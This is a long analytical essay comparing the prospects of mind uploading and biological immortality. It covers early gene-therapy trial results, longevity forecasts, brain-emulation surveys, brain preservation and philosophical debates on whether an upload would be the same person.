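This first trial mainly tests safety. Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People with Glaucoma* describes a single dose and up to five years of follow-up. The investigators plan to treat up to 18 people aged 40 to 85, 12 with glaucoma and the rest with NAION, a sudden form of optic nerve damage. They will count side effects, especially any serious enough to rule out a higher dose, and test vision as a secondary measure.

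The first results came in October 2026, at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Ophthalmology (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). Three glaucoma patients had reached day 56 on the lowest dose. None had a serious adverse event, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next patients. Two also did better on a test of whether they could see small lights at many points across their field of vision. Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* reports an improvement of more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points, so at those points the patients could see a light about two and a half times dimmer than before.

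That is encouraging about safety but weak evidence that the treatment works. There was no untreated group, and everyone knew who had received the drug. Scores on this test vary from day to day, and patients often improve with practice. The doxycycline course ended on day 56, so the results don't show whether the gains last once the genes are off.

Even if the trial succeeded completely, it would not show that reprogramming makes people live longer. Glaucoma blinds people without killing them, and younger cells in one eye would do nothing for the heart. The trial is also far too small to detect an effect on survival. If its 18 patients had an average risk of death of 2% a year, about two would die in five years without treatment. If ER-100 halved that risk, about one would die, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The company's chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson,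 told Ledford that it is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation "at this point in time". The company has reported improvements in mice with liver disease, so the method may work in other organs, but each will need its own way of delivering the genes and its own trials.

### Olshansky's case and the 150-year wager

S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, published in 2024, he and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. By "radical life extension" they meant a gain in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year, which some demographers had expected to continue. Escape velocity would require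 more than three times that pace.

They found that progress had slowed markedly since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, reports that at current death rates, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these places will reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, where the odds are highest, the figures are 12.8% and 4.4%. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in deaths from all causes, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut. The article adds that a life expectancy of 110 would require a cure for most of today's major causes of death. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to a game of Whac-a-Mole, because the longer people live, the more diseases appear.

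De Grey accepted the data but objected to the paper's title. He said the paper gave solid evidence that lifespans would rise by no more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. His objection is reasonable, because between 1990 and 2019 nobody in those countries was taking a drug that repaired ageing, so their death rates cannot show whether one would work. The paper's abstract makes the same exception, describing radical extension as implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed" (quoted in Farrelly, 2024, *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*). The data do rule out the idea that ordinary medicine will keep improving until people stop dying of old age.

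Optimists therefore rely on laboratory results. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of extending lifespan, notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double the life of a worm. But de Grey himself argued that the body's response to starvation, which many proposed drugs imitate, extends life by a smaller proportion in long-lived species than in short-lived ones, and perhaps not by many more years. A drug that added a year to a mouse's three-year life might then add little more than a year to a human's. This is part of his case for repairing damage instead of slowing it.

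Steven Austad, the best-known optimist, has bet money on a breakthrough. In 2000 the biologist was quoted as saying that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and each put $150 into an investment fund, according to Adam Cohen of the Oklahoma Medical Research Foundation. To win, Austad needs somebody to reach 150 by 2150 with their mind intact, McCann reported at the time in *Wanna Bet?*. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*, they doubled the stakes to $600 in total in 2016, and the fund could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the winner's descendants if it keeps growing at the same rate.

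Austad will almost certainly lose the bet unless somebody changes how people age, as he and Olshansky both know. If half of those aged 110 die each year and the rate stays level, a 110-year-old has about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. When James Mitchell Crow revisited the wager for *Nature* in 2026, Olshansky said he was "very optimistic" that scientists would learn to slow biological ageing, and expected it "in our lifetime" (quoted in Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?*). Austad thought they were very close. The two now disagree mainly about how much a treatment could achieve. A treatment that stretched the time it takes for the risk of death to double from eight years to ten would be a historic success, but it probably would not get anyone to 150.

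### Why proof is slow

Thomas Ramge argues in an excerpt from his book *The End of Ageing* (2025) that if a company had a pill today that added 50% to human lifespan, it would take at least 50 years to prove that it worked, because the full effect appears only over a whole lifetime.

He is too pessimistic about proving that a drug does some good. If researchers gave 5,000 people in their seventies a drug that halved their risk of death, and gave another 5,000 a placebo, they would see hundreds fewer deaths in the treated group within five years. But halving the risk adds only about eight years of life. It is harder to show that a drug has changed the rate at which risk rises.

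Suppose one drug immediately halves a person's risk of death, but the risk still doubles every eight years. A second drug doesn't lower the risk but stops it rising, which makes the person biologically immortal. After five years, people on the first drug have 50% of the risk of untreated people, while those on the second have 65%, so a five-year trial would make the less effective drug look better. The two groups have equal risk at eight years. After 24 years, the second group's risk is an eighth of the untreated group's, while the first group's is still half. Even then, nobody would know whether the second drug would keep working for another century.

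A reliable measure of biological age would shorten the wait. Doctors can tell whether a statin is working by measuring cholesterol, without waiting to count heart attacks. Ageing research has no equivalent that everyone accepts, a gap that Mehmood Khan, who runs the research funder Hevolution Foundation, complains about in *Longevity Biotech in 2025*. Several candidates exist, but researchers can fully validate one only by showing that people whose scores improve live longer, which also takes decades.

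The law adds another delay. Ramge points out that American and European regulators do not approve drugs against ageing as such, so companies have to test their treatments on one disease at a time. This is partly why ER-100 is in trials for glaucoma and NAION. A company can win approval this way without finding out how its drug affects lifespan.

People who hope to reach escape velocity cannot wait for proof that a treatment works. A 60-year-old who waited for 30 years of survival data would be 90 before starting treatment, so the first people to benefit would have to take therapies whose long-term effects were unknown. A treatment that stops ageing might be in use for decades before anyone could be sure it worked, which makes it hard to say when biological immortality has arrived.

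## Which could come first

The arrival of uploading would be easier to date than that of biological immortality, because one day a person who had died would be answering questions from a computer, or would seem to be. Nobody is close to uploading a person or to stopping a body from ageing, so people who argue about which would come first mostly compare how hard the two problems look.

### The case for uploading first

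Mind uploading could come first because a scanning team has to read a brain only once, while doctors treating ageing have to keep every organ working for as long as the patient wants to live. The team can also cut the brain as finely as they like, because it doesn't have to work again. They might not need to understand the brain to copy it, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read.

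Unlike a photocopied page, a copied brain has to go on learning, by rules that a scan doesn't record. Doctors can also often treat what they don't understand. Surgeons replaced worn hips long before anyone could explain in detail why the cartilage failed.

Emulations would be quicker to test than treatments for ageing. Researchers could teach a mouse to run a maze, scan its brain and put the emulation in a virtual copy of the maze. If the emulation got lost, they could change one setting and start again from the same state, hundreds of times if necessary. A trial of an anti-ageing drug takes years, and researchers can't restart it with the same patients.

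Quick tests would miss problems that take years to develop, though. To see how an emulated person's character held up over five years, researchers would have to run the emulation for five subjective years. They would then have nothing to compare it with, because the scan would have destroyed the original and nobody would know how that person would have changed. If the first volunteers were alive when the scan began, a failed upload would also mean the volunteer's death.

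Supporters also argue that brains could be preserved until uploading is possible. In the essay *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) proposed filling brains with chemical fixatives and hardening them in plastic, which he thought would keep them unchanged for thousands of years. People who died now could then be stored for a century and wake up when the technology was ready. He imagined that by 2110 uploading would be as ordinary as laser eye surgery, and that patients would go home from hospital in robot bodies.

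Preserving brains might let many more people benefit from uploading, but it would not make uploading possible any sooner, and a preserved brain could just as well be kept for biological repair.

### The case for life extension first

Medicine can help people long before it stops ageing. A drug that gave people five more healthy years would be worth taking even if nothing better followed, and the profits could pay for research on the next one. ER-100 could save people's sight even if it didn't extend their lives. A partly working upload would help a patient far less. Few people would give up a healthy body to become an emulation that had most of their memories but couldn't form new ones.

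Unfinished emulations could still be useful to scientists. Schons expects brain models to replace some experiments on living subjects, for example in mental health research, and that might attract money well before anyone could upload. So far, only a few hundred people worldwide work on emulation. Small medical gains may also never add up to biological immortality. The argument from useful steps therefore makes it very likely that people will live somewhat longer before anyone uploads, but it is a much weaker reason to expect biological immortality first.

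Life extension also needs no theory of consciousness. If doctors clear a woman's arteries, nobody doubts that she is still conscious and still the same person. Anyone considering uploading has to ask whether both would be true of the upload, and so does any regulator deciding whether the procedure treats patients or kills them.

Hayworth thinks these doubts will fade once a few people have uploaded successfully. He compares uploading to an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain enough to stop its neurons communicating for up to an hour. Patients recover with their memories, and surgeons didn't need a theory of consciousness before offering the operation. This is good evidence that long-term memory survives without continuous brain activity. But the same brain starts up again afterwards, which doesn't happen in uploading. An upload might also say that it felt fine even if it felt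 nothing, so even several such reports would not settle the matter. Philosophical doubt probably won't stop engineers from building an emulation, but it could delay public use.

### What neuroscientists and Schons expect

The best evidence of expert opinion on emulation comes from a survey of 312 neuroscientists, reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). Of the respondents, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory or related topics, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Between August and October 2024, the researchers asked them when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. These were the median answers.

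| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list on which the options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". The median of 2125 could therefore reflect a wide range of opinions. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. However, the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to answer it.

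The survey also covered whether uploading from a preserved brain is possible in theory. Suppose scientists had a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain, but recordings of neural activity only from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the scientists could build an emulation that behaved as if it had the original animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal while it was alive, the median estimate rose to 62%.

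An easier question was whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median answer among neuroscientists who study memory was 41%, but they disagreed strongly, with answers clustering around 10% and 75%.

Schons is more optimistic. He thinks researchers could emulate a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s, if they first succeed with an animal that has under a million neurons. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His late-2040s date is well before the year the median neuroscientist gave with 10% confidence.

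One reason to take Schons seriously is how fast cost estimates have fallen. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole mapping project would take up to 17 years. Schons, who found emulation absurd at the time, now sees a way to map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The neuroscientists answered before the release of PATHFINDER, one of the tools that changed his mind, and some might give earlier dates today. Even with cheaper maps, though, researchers would still need to find out how the neurons behave.

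Forecasts for ageing are vaguer. In *Structural brain preservation* (2024), McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues thought it unlikely that medicine would slow ageing enough in the next few decades to extend maximum lifespan much. Their colleagues included the ageing researcher João Pedro de Magalhães and the geneticist George Church. But they were arguing for brain preservation, and their argument is stronger if a cure for ageing is far off.

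None of the dates for emulation are estimates of when ordinary people could upload. The neuroscientists were forecasting a single emulation of one human, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. Suppose the world could upload one person in the first year and then doubled its capacity every two years, which would be very fast for such a complicated procedure. About 60 million people die each year, and it would take 52 years before that many could upload in a year. That would be 2100 if the first personal upload happened in 2048, or 2177 if it happened in 2125. A gene therapy against ageing might not spread much faster than this, but a pill could, because factories already make pills for hundreds of millions of people.

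### How advanced AI changes the comparison

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in August 2026 that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported that he repeated the forecast in September after Anthropic's AI, Claude, found a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. He said AI would have to contribute at every stage of biomedical research and development for this to happen, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

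In November Amodei went further in a video for investors, predicting that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He was selling shares at the time. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. In August Amodei had been more modest, conceding that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

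Curing most disease would not cure ageing. Suppose AI helped doctors prevent 90% of deaths at every age, but the remaining risk of death still doubled every eight years. People would gain about 27 years of life and then die of old age much as they do now. Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI suggested a larger gain, a doubling of life expectancy, and The Decoder notes that his timeline of five to ten years starts when powerful AI arrives. To raise life expectancy from 80 to 160 without slowing ageing, doctors would have to cut the risk of death at every age to about a thousandth of today's. Slowing ageing itself would be more practical, but people who lived to 160 would still not be biologically immortal.

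The same essay argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, according to Fortune (2026). A tenfold speed-up would also help neuroscientists, and the human emulation they expected about a century after the survey would arrive about a decade after it. If AI sped up both fields equally, the gap would shrink but the order would stay the same, though work that AI can't speed up could still change the order.

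Emulation depends mostly on laboratory work. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps, because chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. Even if an AI as good as the best human scientists started tomorrow, it would have to grow neurons in dishes to learn how they change with experience, and the neurons take one to three months to mature. It would also have to test the whole method on mice before risking a human brain. It would then cut the human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each, and soak, swell and stain every block, which takes four or five days each. Photographing them all within a year might require 16,000 microscopes, more than anyone has built. The project might take six months if every step worked first time, but a year is a more realistic minimum, and it could easily take several.

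Treatments for ageing have to go through clinical trials. Drug company executives and doctors told Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, that AI cannot bypass trials and approvals. AI could design better drugs and select more suitable patients, but researchers would still have to wait 20 years to see how a treated 70-year-old fares at 90, so proving that a treatment had stopped ageing would take decades.

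The best argument for uploading first is that, with very capable AI, a human emulation could take a year or two, while proof of biological immortality could hardly take less than 20 years. But it's a little unfair to compare the first emulation with the first *proven* cure. People might already have received a treatment that stopped ageing by the time the first emulation ran, and the emulation would need years of testing too.

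If AI brought both within a decade, the order would also matter much less for population. At the doubling rate assumed above, only about 60 people would have uploaded in the first ten years. Someone who expected a cure for ageing soon would have little reason to upload.

### Preserving brains until either one arrives

Brain preservation could make the order matter less to people who expect to die before either technology is ready. McKenzie and colleagues call it a potential bridge to future medicine. It has two main forms, and the choice between them depends partly on which technology someone expects to arrive.

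In cryonics, technicians cool the brain while pumping antifreeze through its blood vessels. If the antifreeze reaches every part of the brain, the tissue turns to a kind of glass and no ice forms. The chemicals are toxic, but they alter the brain's own molecules very little, so there is still hope that doctors could one day warm the brain and revive it.

In the other form, fixation, technicians use chemicals such as formaldehyde, which bind the brain's proteins together and set the tissue like a gel. They can then store the brain cheaply in liquid, or add antifreeze and cool it. Hayworth's plastic blocks also start with fixation. Researchers have shown that fixation followed by cooling can keep a mammal's connectome intact, but undoing the chemical bonds is far beyond present technology, so a person who chooses fixation is mostly hoping to be uploaded.

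Long storage can also make a preserved brain harder to analyze. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* explains that fixed brains stored in fluid keep their shape for years or decades, but the antibodies scientists use to find particular proteins gradually stop working on them. A future scanning team might find every connection in such a brain but be unable to tell how strong some of them were.

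Brain preservation after a real death also seldom goes as smoothly as it does in animal experiments. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman who planned for her brain to be preserved. Her body reached the pathology department and cooled to 0 °C within six hours of her death, and the autopsy took place the next morning. Her brain then spent two weeks in fixative. Pathologists could still see synapses in a tiny sample from the back of the brain, but the tissue was full of small holes. McKenzie and colleagues argue that holes like these may squash surrounding structures without erasing the information in them. That is possible, but nobody has confirmed it by recovering a memory from such a brain.

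*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025, using questions similar to those the same team asked neuroscientists. It described an ideal case in which a patient's brain was preserved within minutes and later tests found it intact down to the synapses. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held the psychological information needed for revival, according to Gizmodo. Neurosurgeons gave 72%, but they were one of several specialities in the sample, so there may have been few of them.

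Doctors know a lot about dying patients but have no special knowledge of what computers will do in 2100, so their answers are probably more useful as a guide to whether they would cooperate. Preservation works best if it starts before the heart stops, which no country allows. epocrates reports that 44.3% of the doctors supported starting at that stage, once the patient was unconscious, for terminally ill patients who had chosen both assisted dying and preservation, while 28.8% opposed it. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a preservation organisation, so the team has a stake in the subject, though the results do not strongly favour preservation.

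Even a perfectly preserved brain needs someone to look after it. If a storage company had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Multiplying this by the neuroscientists' 40% gives about a 15% chance that an emulation would still be possible after 100 years, assuming ideal preservation and that somebody chose to build one. That chance might appeal to someone whose alternative is cremation, but few people have acted on it so far. Preservation organisations have stored several hundred people and signed up thousands more, according to Unpublished's *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body*.

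### Could uploading lead back to a living body?

Uploading might also help bring about biological immortality. Uploaded scientists could work on ageing around the clock, and if they ran faster than biological colleagues, they could do more theoretical work in a year. Their experiments would not run any faster, so a biologist who thought a thousand times faster than a human would wait 3,000 subjective years for a mouse to live out its three-year life. AI systems might also already be working on ageing by the time scientists are uploaded, since AI good enough to make uploading possible soon would probably be good at biology too.

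As research models, brain emulations would help with only part of the problem of aging. Researchers could remove synapses from one to see how memory fails in Alzheimer's disease, for example, but could not use it to find out why arteries stiffen, because it has no arteries.

Some people hope that uploads could wait in a computer until medicine can give them young bodies. A robot body would be fairly simple, and Hayworth's imagined patient gets one on the day she wakes up. A biological body would be much harder. A cloned body would grow up with its own brain, wired by its own experiences, and would presumably be a person. Engineers would have to rewire that brain to move an upload into it, which would amount to killing the person. They would also have to work on a living brain, whereas a scanning team can work on dead tissue. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, so a machine that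 set a million of them every second would need more than five years.

Engineers who could build a living brain to order could presumably also repair an old one, so uploaded people would probably be able to return to biological bodies only after ageing had been cured, if at all. They should expect to stay uploaded or live as robots. This supports the population argument because it makes a later rush back into biological bodies less likely, although robots also need room and materials.

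### What each order would require

For uploading to come first, the structure of a dead brain would have to contain enough information for researchers to work out how its neurons behaved. Most of the rules of learning would also have to be the same for everyone, and somebody would have to spend tens of billions of dollars before any patient benefited. Uploading would be more likely to come first if ageing proved especially hard to treat in the brain, as the Skolkovo model of DNA mutations implies.

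For biological immortality to come first, doctors would need repairs for every vital organ, including the brain, and patients willing to use them for decades without proof. A trusted measure of biological age would probably help more than any single drug. Emulation would also have to meet serious obstacles. Schons mentions one possibility, that scientists might discover they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule, not just a few, to predict what a neuron will do.

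Modest life extension will almost certainly come before both uploading and biological immortality. After that, a generic human emulation looks somewhat more likely to come next than a proven cure for ageing, mainly because researchers can test it faster. Whether personal uploading will come before biological immortality is close to a guess. The population argument requires more than a first upload, because it depends on millions of people being able to afford uploading while everyone else is still growing old.

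## Whether an upload is a survivor, and how to count uploads

Suppose a scan destroys the brain of an 80-year-old woman, and the operators start one upload from the scan. If the upload is the same woman, nobody has died. If it is somebody new who has her memories, there has been one death and something like one birth. If it isn't conscious, there has been one death and no birth, though the computer imitating her still uses electricity.

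Her flat is empty in all three cases, so uploading frees the same amount of housing and food whatever the upload turns out to be. But if uploads are not survivors, that space and food are available only because people have died, and anyone who recommended uploading to healthy people to reduce crowding would be recommending their deaths.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned.

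### Could an upload be conscious?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for instance if it can feel a toothache. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer could be conscious if it were organised in the right way. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. The two camps disagree about whether consciousness is like computation, which a simulated computer really does perform, or like rain, which doesn't make anything wet when it is simulated.

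Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He argues that nobody can explain how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he knows of no difference in principle that favours neurons.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The man behaves as he always has and still says he sees sunsets in full colour. If chips cannot support consciousness, his must vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end a full mental life. If it faded, there might be a stage at which he saw the sunset in black and white but still believed he was seeing red. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that the man would stay fully conscious even after the last neuron was replaced.

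The argument assumes that chips can copy everything relevant that neurons do, which may be false if some of it can't be computed. A biological theorist could also accept that the man's experience would fade. The chips guarantee that he will say "red" whatever he experiences, so his saying it isn't evidence that he sees red. Chalmers admits that such a loss is logically possible, but thinks few people would take it seriously once they had friends with partly artificial brains who seemed normal. He may be right about how people would react, but their reaction wouldn't show that no experience had been lost.

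Neuroscientists are divided too. Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues surveyed 2,657 of them for *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (2026). About 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 35% agreed that a human is a set of functions that could run on different physical materials. So more than a quarter accepted the first claim without accepting the second. Only 22% agreed that neuroscience will achieve uploading. These figures are only a rough guide, because the response rate was 1.4% and people interested in the philosophy were probably more likely to reply.

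### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload could be exactly like a person and still be somebody else. Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, uses billiard balls to explain the difference between being exactly alike and being the same thing. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and a white ball that someone paints red is still the same ball.

Philosophers who believe in bodily continuity think a person survives only as long as enough of their brain or body does. Those who believe in psychological continuity think a person survives if their memories, intentions and character carry on, with the right sort of causal link between earlier and later states. Parfit argued that we should care about those psychological links whether or not they make the later person the same as the earlier one. These three views have different implications for the main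 ways of uploading.

| View | The scan destroys the brain | The scan leaves the person alive | Chips gradually replace the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Death | The person in the body is the original | Death, but at no obvious moment |
| Psychological continuity | Survival | Both have a claim to be the original | Survival |
| Parfit | About as good as survival | The person has about as good as survival in the upload, even if the body soon dies | About as good as survival |

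Each of the first two views fits some familiar cases. According to an article on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, we may think someone has died once their consciousness has permanently ended, even if their heart is still beating, which suggests that people are minds. But if we are human organisms, according to the article, a patient whose mind moves to a machine clearly does not survive.

### The scan that leaves the original alive

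The strongest reason for pessimism comes from a scan that does no harm. Suppose technicians scan a man called Dave and start an upload, and Dave goes home afterwards. He still has his house and his friends, and it seems natural to treat the upload as a copy with no claim to either. Chalmers turns this into an argument:

1. If the scan leaves Dave alive, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave when the scan leaves him alive, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
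3. So if the scan destroys his brain, the upload is not Dave.

One response is to deny the second step. Closest-continuer theorists think a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, Dave is the man in his body while that body is alive, and the upload after it dies. But this makes survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If the upload started running on Monday and Dave's body died on Tuesday, the upload would become Dave on Tuesday without anything in the computer changing.

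The optimist can instead deny the first step and treat the scan as a fork, so that Dave continues as both the living body and the upload. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply. Surgeons have done something similar to a few people with severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit gives a simplified example of how these patients respond to tests. A patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and is asked to write down the only colour they can see. One hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue". If one stream of consciousness can divide in two, an upload and a living body could both carry on from the same past.

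In The New Atlantis, the physicist Mark Gubrud argues that a mind cannot move. He says that people who talk about "transferring" a mind are treating it as a soul under another name, because a scanner can only make a copy, and taking a brain apart kills its owner. He is right that only information travels from the brain to the computer. But psychological continuity doesn't require a soul. Parfit points out that someone who thinks every mental event is a physical event can still hold that a person continues wherever the right psychological links do. Gubrud has a good argument against careless talk of "transfer", but he still needs a separate reason to think that a person must keep the same body.

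### Gradual replacement

Chalmers gives the best argument that a person survives uploading. He imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in the first month, when 99% of his brain is untouched, or in any particular month after that. But if he survives every step, he survives becoming an upload. If speed makes no difference, he should also survive when the replacement takes hours, minutes or seconds, and even when it happens all at once, which is very close to destructive uploading.

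Many small steps can add up to a big difference, though, as when someone goes bald one hair at a time. Parfit imagines a range of operations that replace 30%, 50% or 70% of someone's cells at once. Anyone who thinks the person survives if no cells are replaced and dies if all of them are must either find a borderline in between or accept that in some cases there is no fact about whether the person survived.

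In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that a person could survive gradual replacement but not the scan. A car that gets a new part every year is still the same car, but if a mechanic scrapped it overnight and built the same model from new parts, the owner would have a different car. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, whom Weber is answering, think the speed cannot matter. Replacing a brain's neurons at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no non-arbitrary point between that rate and instant replacement at which going faster would become fatal. Weber replies that speed matters only as a sign of whether old parts remain to help cause each later state of the whole. They do in a gradual replacement, but a sudden one breaks that causal chain. For the same reason, he says, a Michelangelo statue rebuilt from its original marble centuries after it had crumbled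 would be a replica.

Weber's view fits how people think about ordinary objects such as statues and cars, but it is less clear that it applies to people themselves. A patient choosing between the two methods would want to know why this particular chain of causes should decide whether she wakes up.

Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest kind and would be happy to undergo it. He leans towards optimism about destructive scans too, but says he would hesitate before having one. Gradual uploading is the furthest from existing technology, since it would take something like tiny robots that each learn how one living neuron behaves and then replace it. Laboratories that map brains today work on dead tissue, so the first people to upload would probably have to accept destructive scanning, the method Chalmers is unsure about.

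### Parfit's answer

Parfit's best-known example is a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. A new model leaves the traveller on Earth alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit argues that the traveller's prospects are "about as good as ordinary survival", though most people would find the replica's promises a small comfort.

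Parfit's reasoning depends on cases where one person becomes two. The two cannot both be the original, because they are different people. But each has the same psychological links to the original that would have counted as survival if the other had never existed, so the original seems to have lost nothing that matters. Parfit concludes that those links are what we have reason to care about. On this view, once we know everything about his body and mind, asking whether an upload is "really" Dave is like asking whether a few trees on a hill are a copse, where the answer would tell us only about the word.

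Parfit's view would remove much of the fear of uploading if people could believe it, but Parfit (1987) admitted that he found it hard to believe himself. If a clinic had just started running an upload of Dave and then offered to kill the original Dave painlessly, Parfit's view would give him little selfish reason to refuse, apart from the few minutes of memories he would lose. Almost anybody would refuse, and it isn't obvious that they would be making a mistake.

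Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers reports that in 2009, 38% of 931 philosophers leaned towards thinking that a teletransporter like Parfit's preserves the traveller, and 31% towards thinking that it kills them. Survival is harder to accept in the case of uploading because it also changes what the person is made of. When about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about uploading itself in 2020, 54% leaned towards death and 27% towards survival. No experiment could settle the question, because an upload that was only a replica would remember starting the procedure and would be as sure that it had survived as a real survivor would be.

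### Four ways to count

Suppose a scan destroys Anna's brain when she is 40, and the operators start three uploads. Two run at the speed of a biological brain, and the third runs ten times as fast. A year later, Anna has no living body, and all three uploads are running. Two feel 41 and the third feels 50, so together they have lived 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 subjective years since the scan. How many of the people who existed before the scan are still alive depends on the theory of personal identity.

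| View | Bodies | Running minds | Original persons alive | Subjective years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three uploads are Anna | 0 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Three people shared Anna's body before the scan | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Anna died with her brain | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Uploads are not conscious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first view, that all three are Anna, is hard to maintain for long. After a year the fast upload has ten years of memories that the others lack, and its politics may have changed. If it has also fallen in love and the others haven't, this view implies the contradiction that Anna both is and isn't in love.

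The second view comes from the philosopher David Lewis, and Parfit disputed it. Lewis suggested that when one person seems to split into two, there were two people all along who shared their early lives, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of people alive at a given time depend on whether any of them are copied later. Anna would have counted as three people at the age of five because of something the operators did 35 years later.

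On the third view, the uploads are three new people, each with Anna's memories up to age 40. Parfit would also say that none of them is strictly Anna, but he would not think this was bad for her.

The choice of count matters when operators delete an upload. Suppose they delete the two slower uploads. If all three were Anna, she is still alive. If Lewis is right, two of the three people who once shared her body have died. If Anna died in the scan, the operators have killed two new people. The number of subjective years lived per calendar year has fallen only from 12 to 10, whereas deleting the fast upload instead would have cut it to 2.

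Demand for housing and food depends on the number of bodies. Demand for computing depends more on subjective years, because an upload that runs ten times faster needs roughly ten times as many calculations a day. The number of original persons measures how many deaths uploading has prevented. A forecast of "a billion uploads" could therefore mean a billion people saved from death, or one person copied a billion times for cheap labour.

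### Who would upload?

Surveys suggest that a large minority of people would consider uploading. Fortune (2023) reported a survey in which 41% of Americans in households earning over $250,000 said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19% of those in households earning under $50,000.

Thornton, Lang and colleagues asked more detailed questions in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024). Their 128 participants spent about 71 minutes on a website that followed two fictional uploads, using clips from a television comedy and a video game. Afterwards 38% said they would upload if their body were dying. In an online study of 82 people in 2020, just over a quarter had said yes, and almost twice as many had said no. The increase may be partly due to the clips, because no control group answered without watching them.

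Some of the other answers count against the population argument. Life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular form of existence, and just over half wanted a physical body. Most participants worried that they would not truly be themselves, and only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. When they ranked 13 attractions of uploading, being there for loved ones came first with 165 points. Using fewer of the planet's resources came twelfth with 13, so hardly any of them would upload for that reason, even though doing so may save resources.

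Some uploaded people would not want to live forever. In one study, 41% of participants preferred a fixed extension of life to immortality, often because they feared boredom or loneliness. If people acted on this preference, the number of uploads would grow more slowly than if nobody chose to stop.

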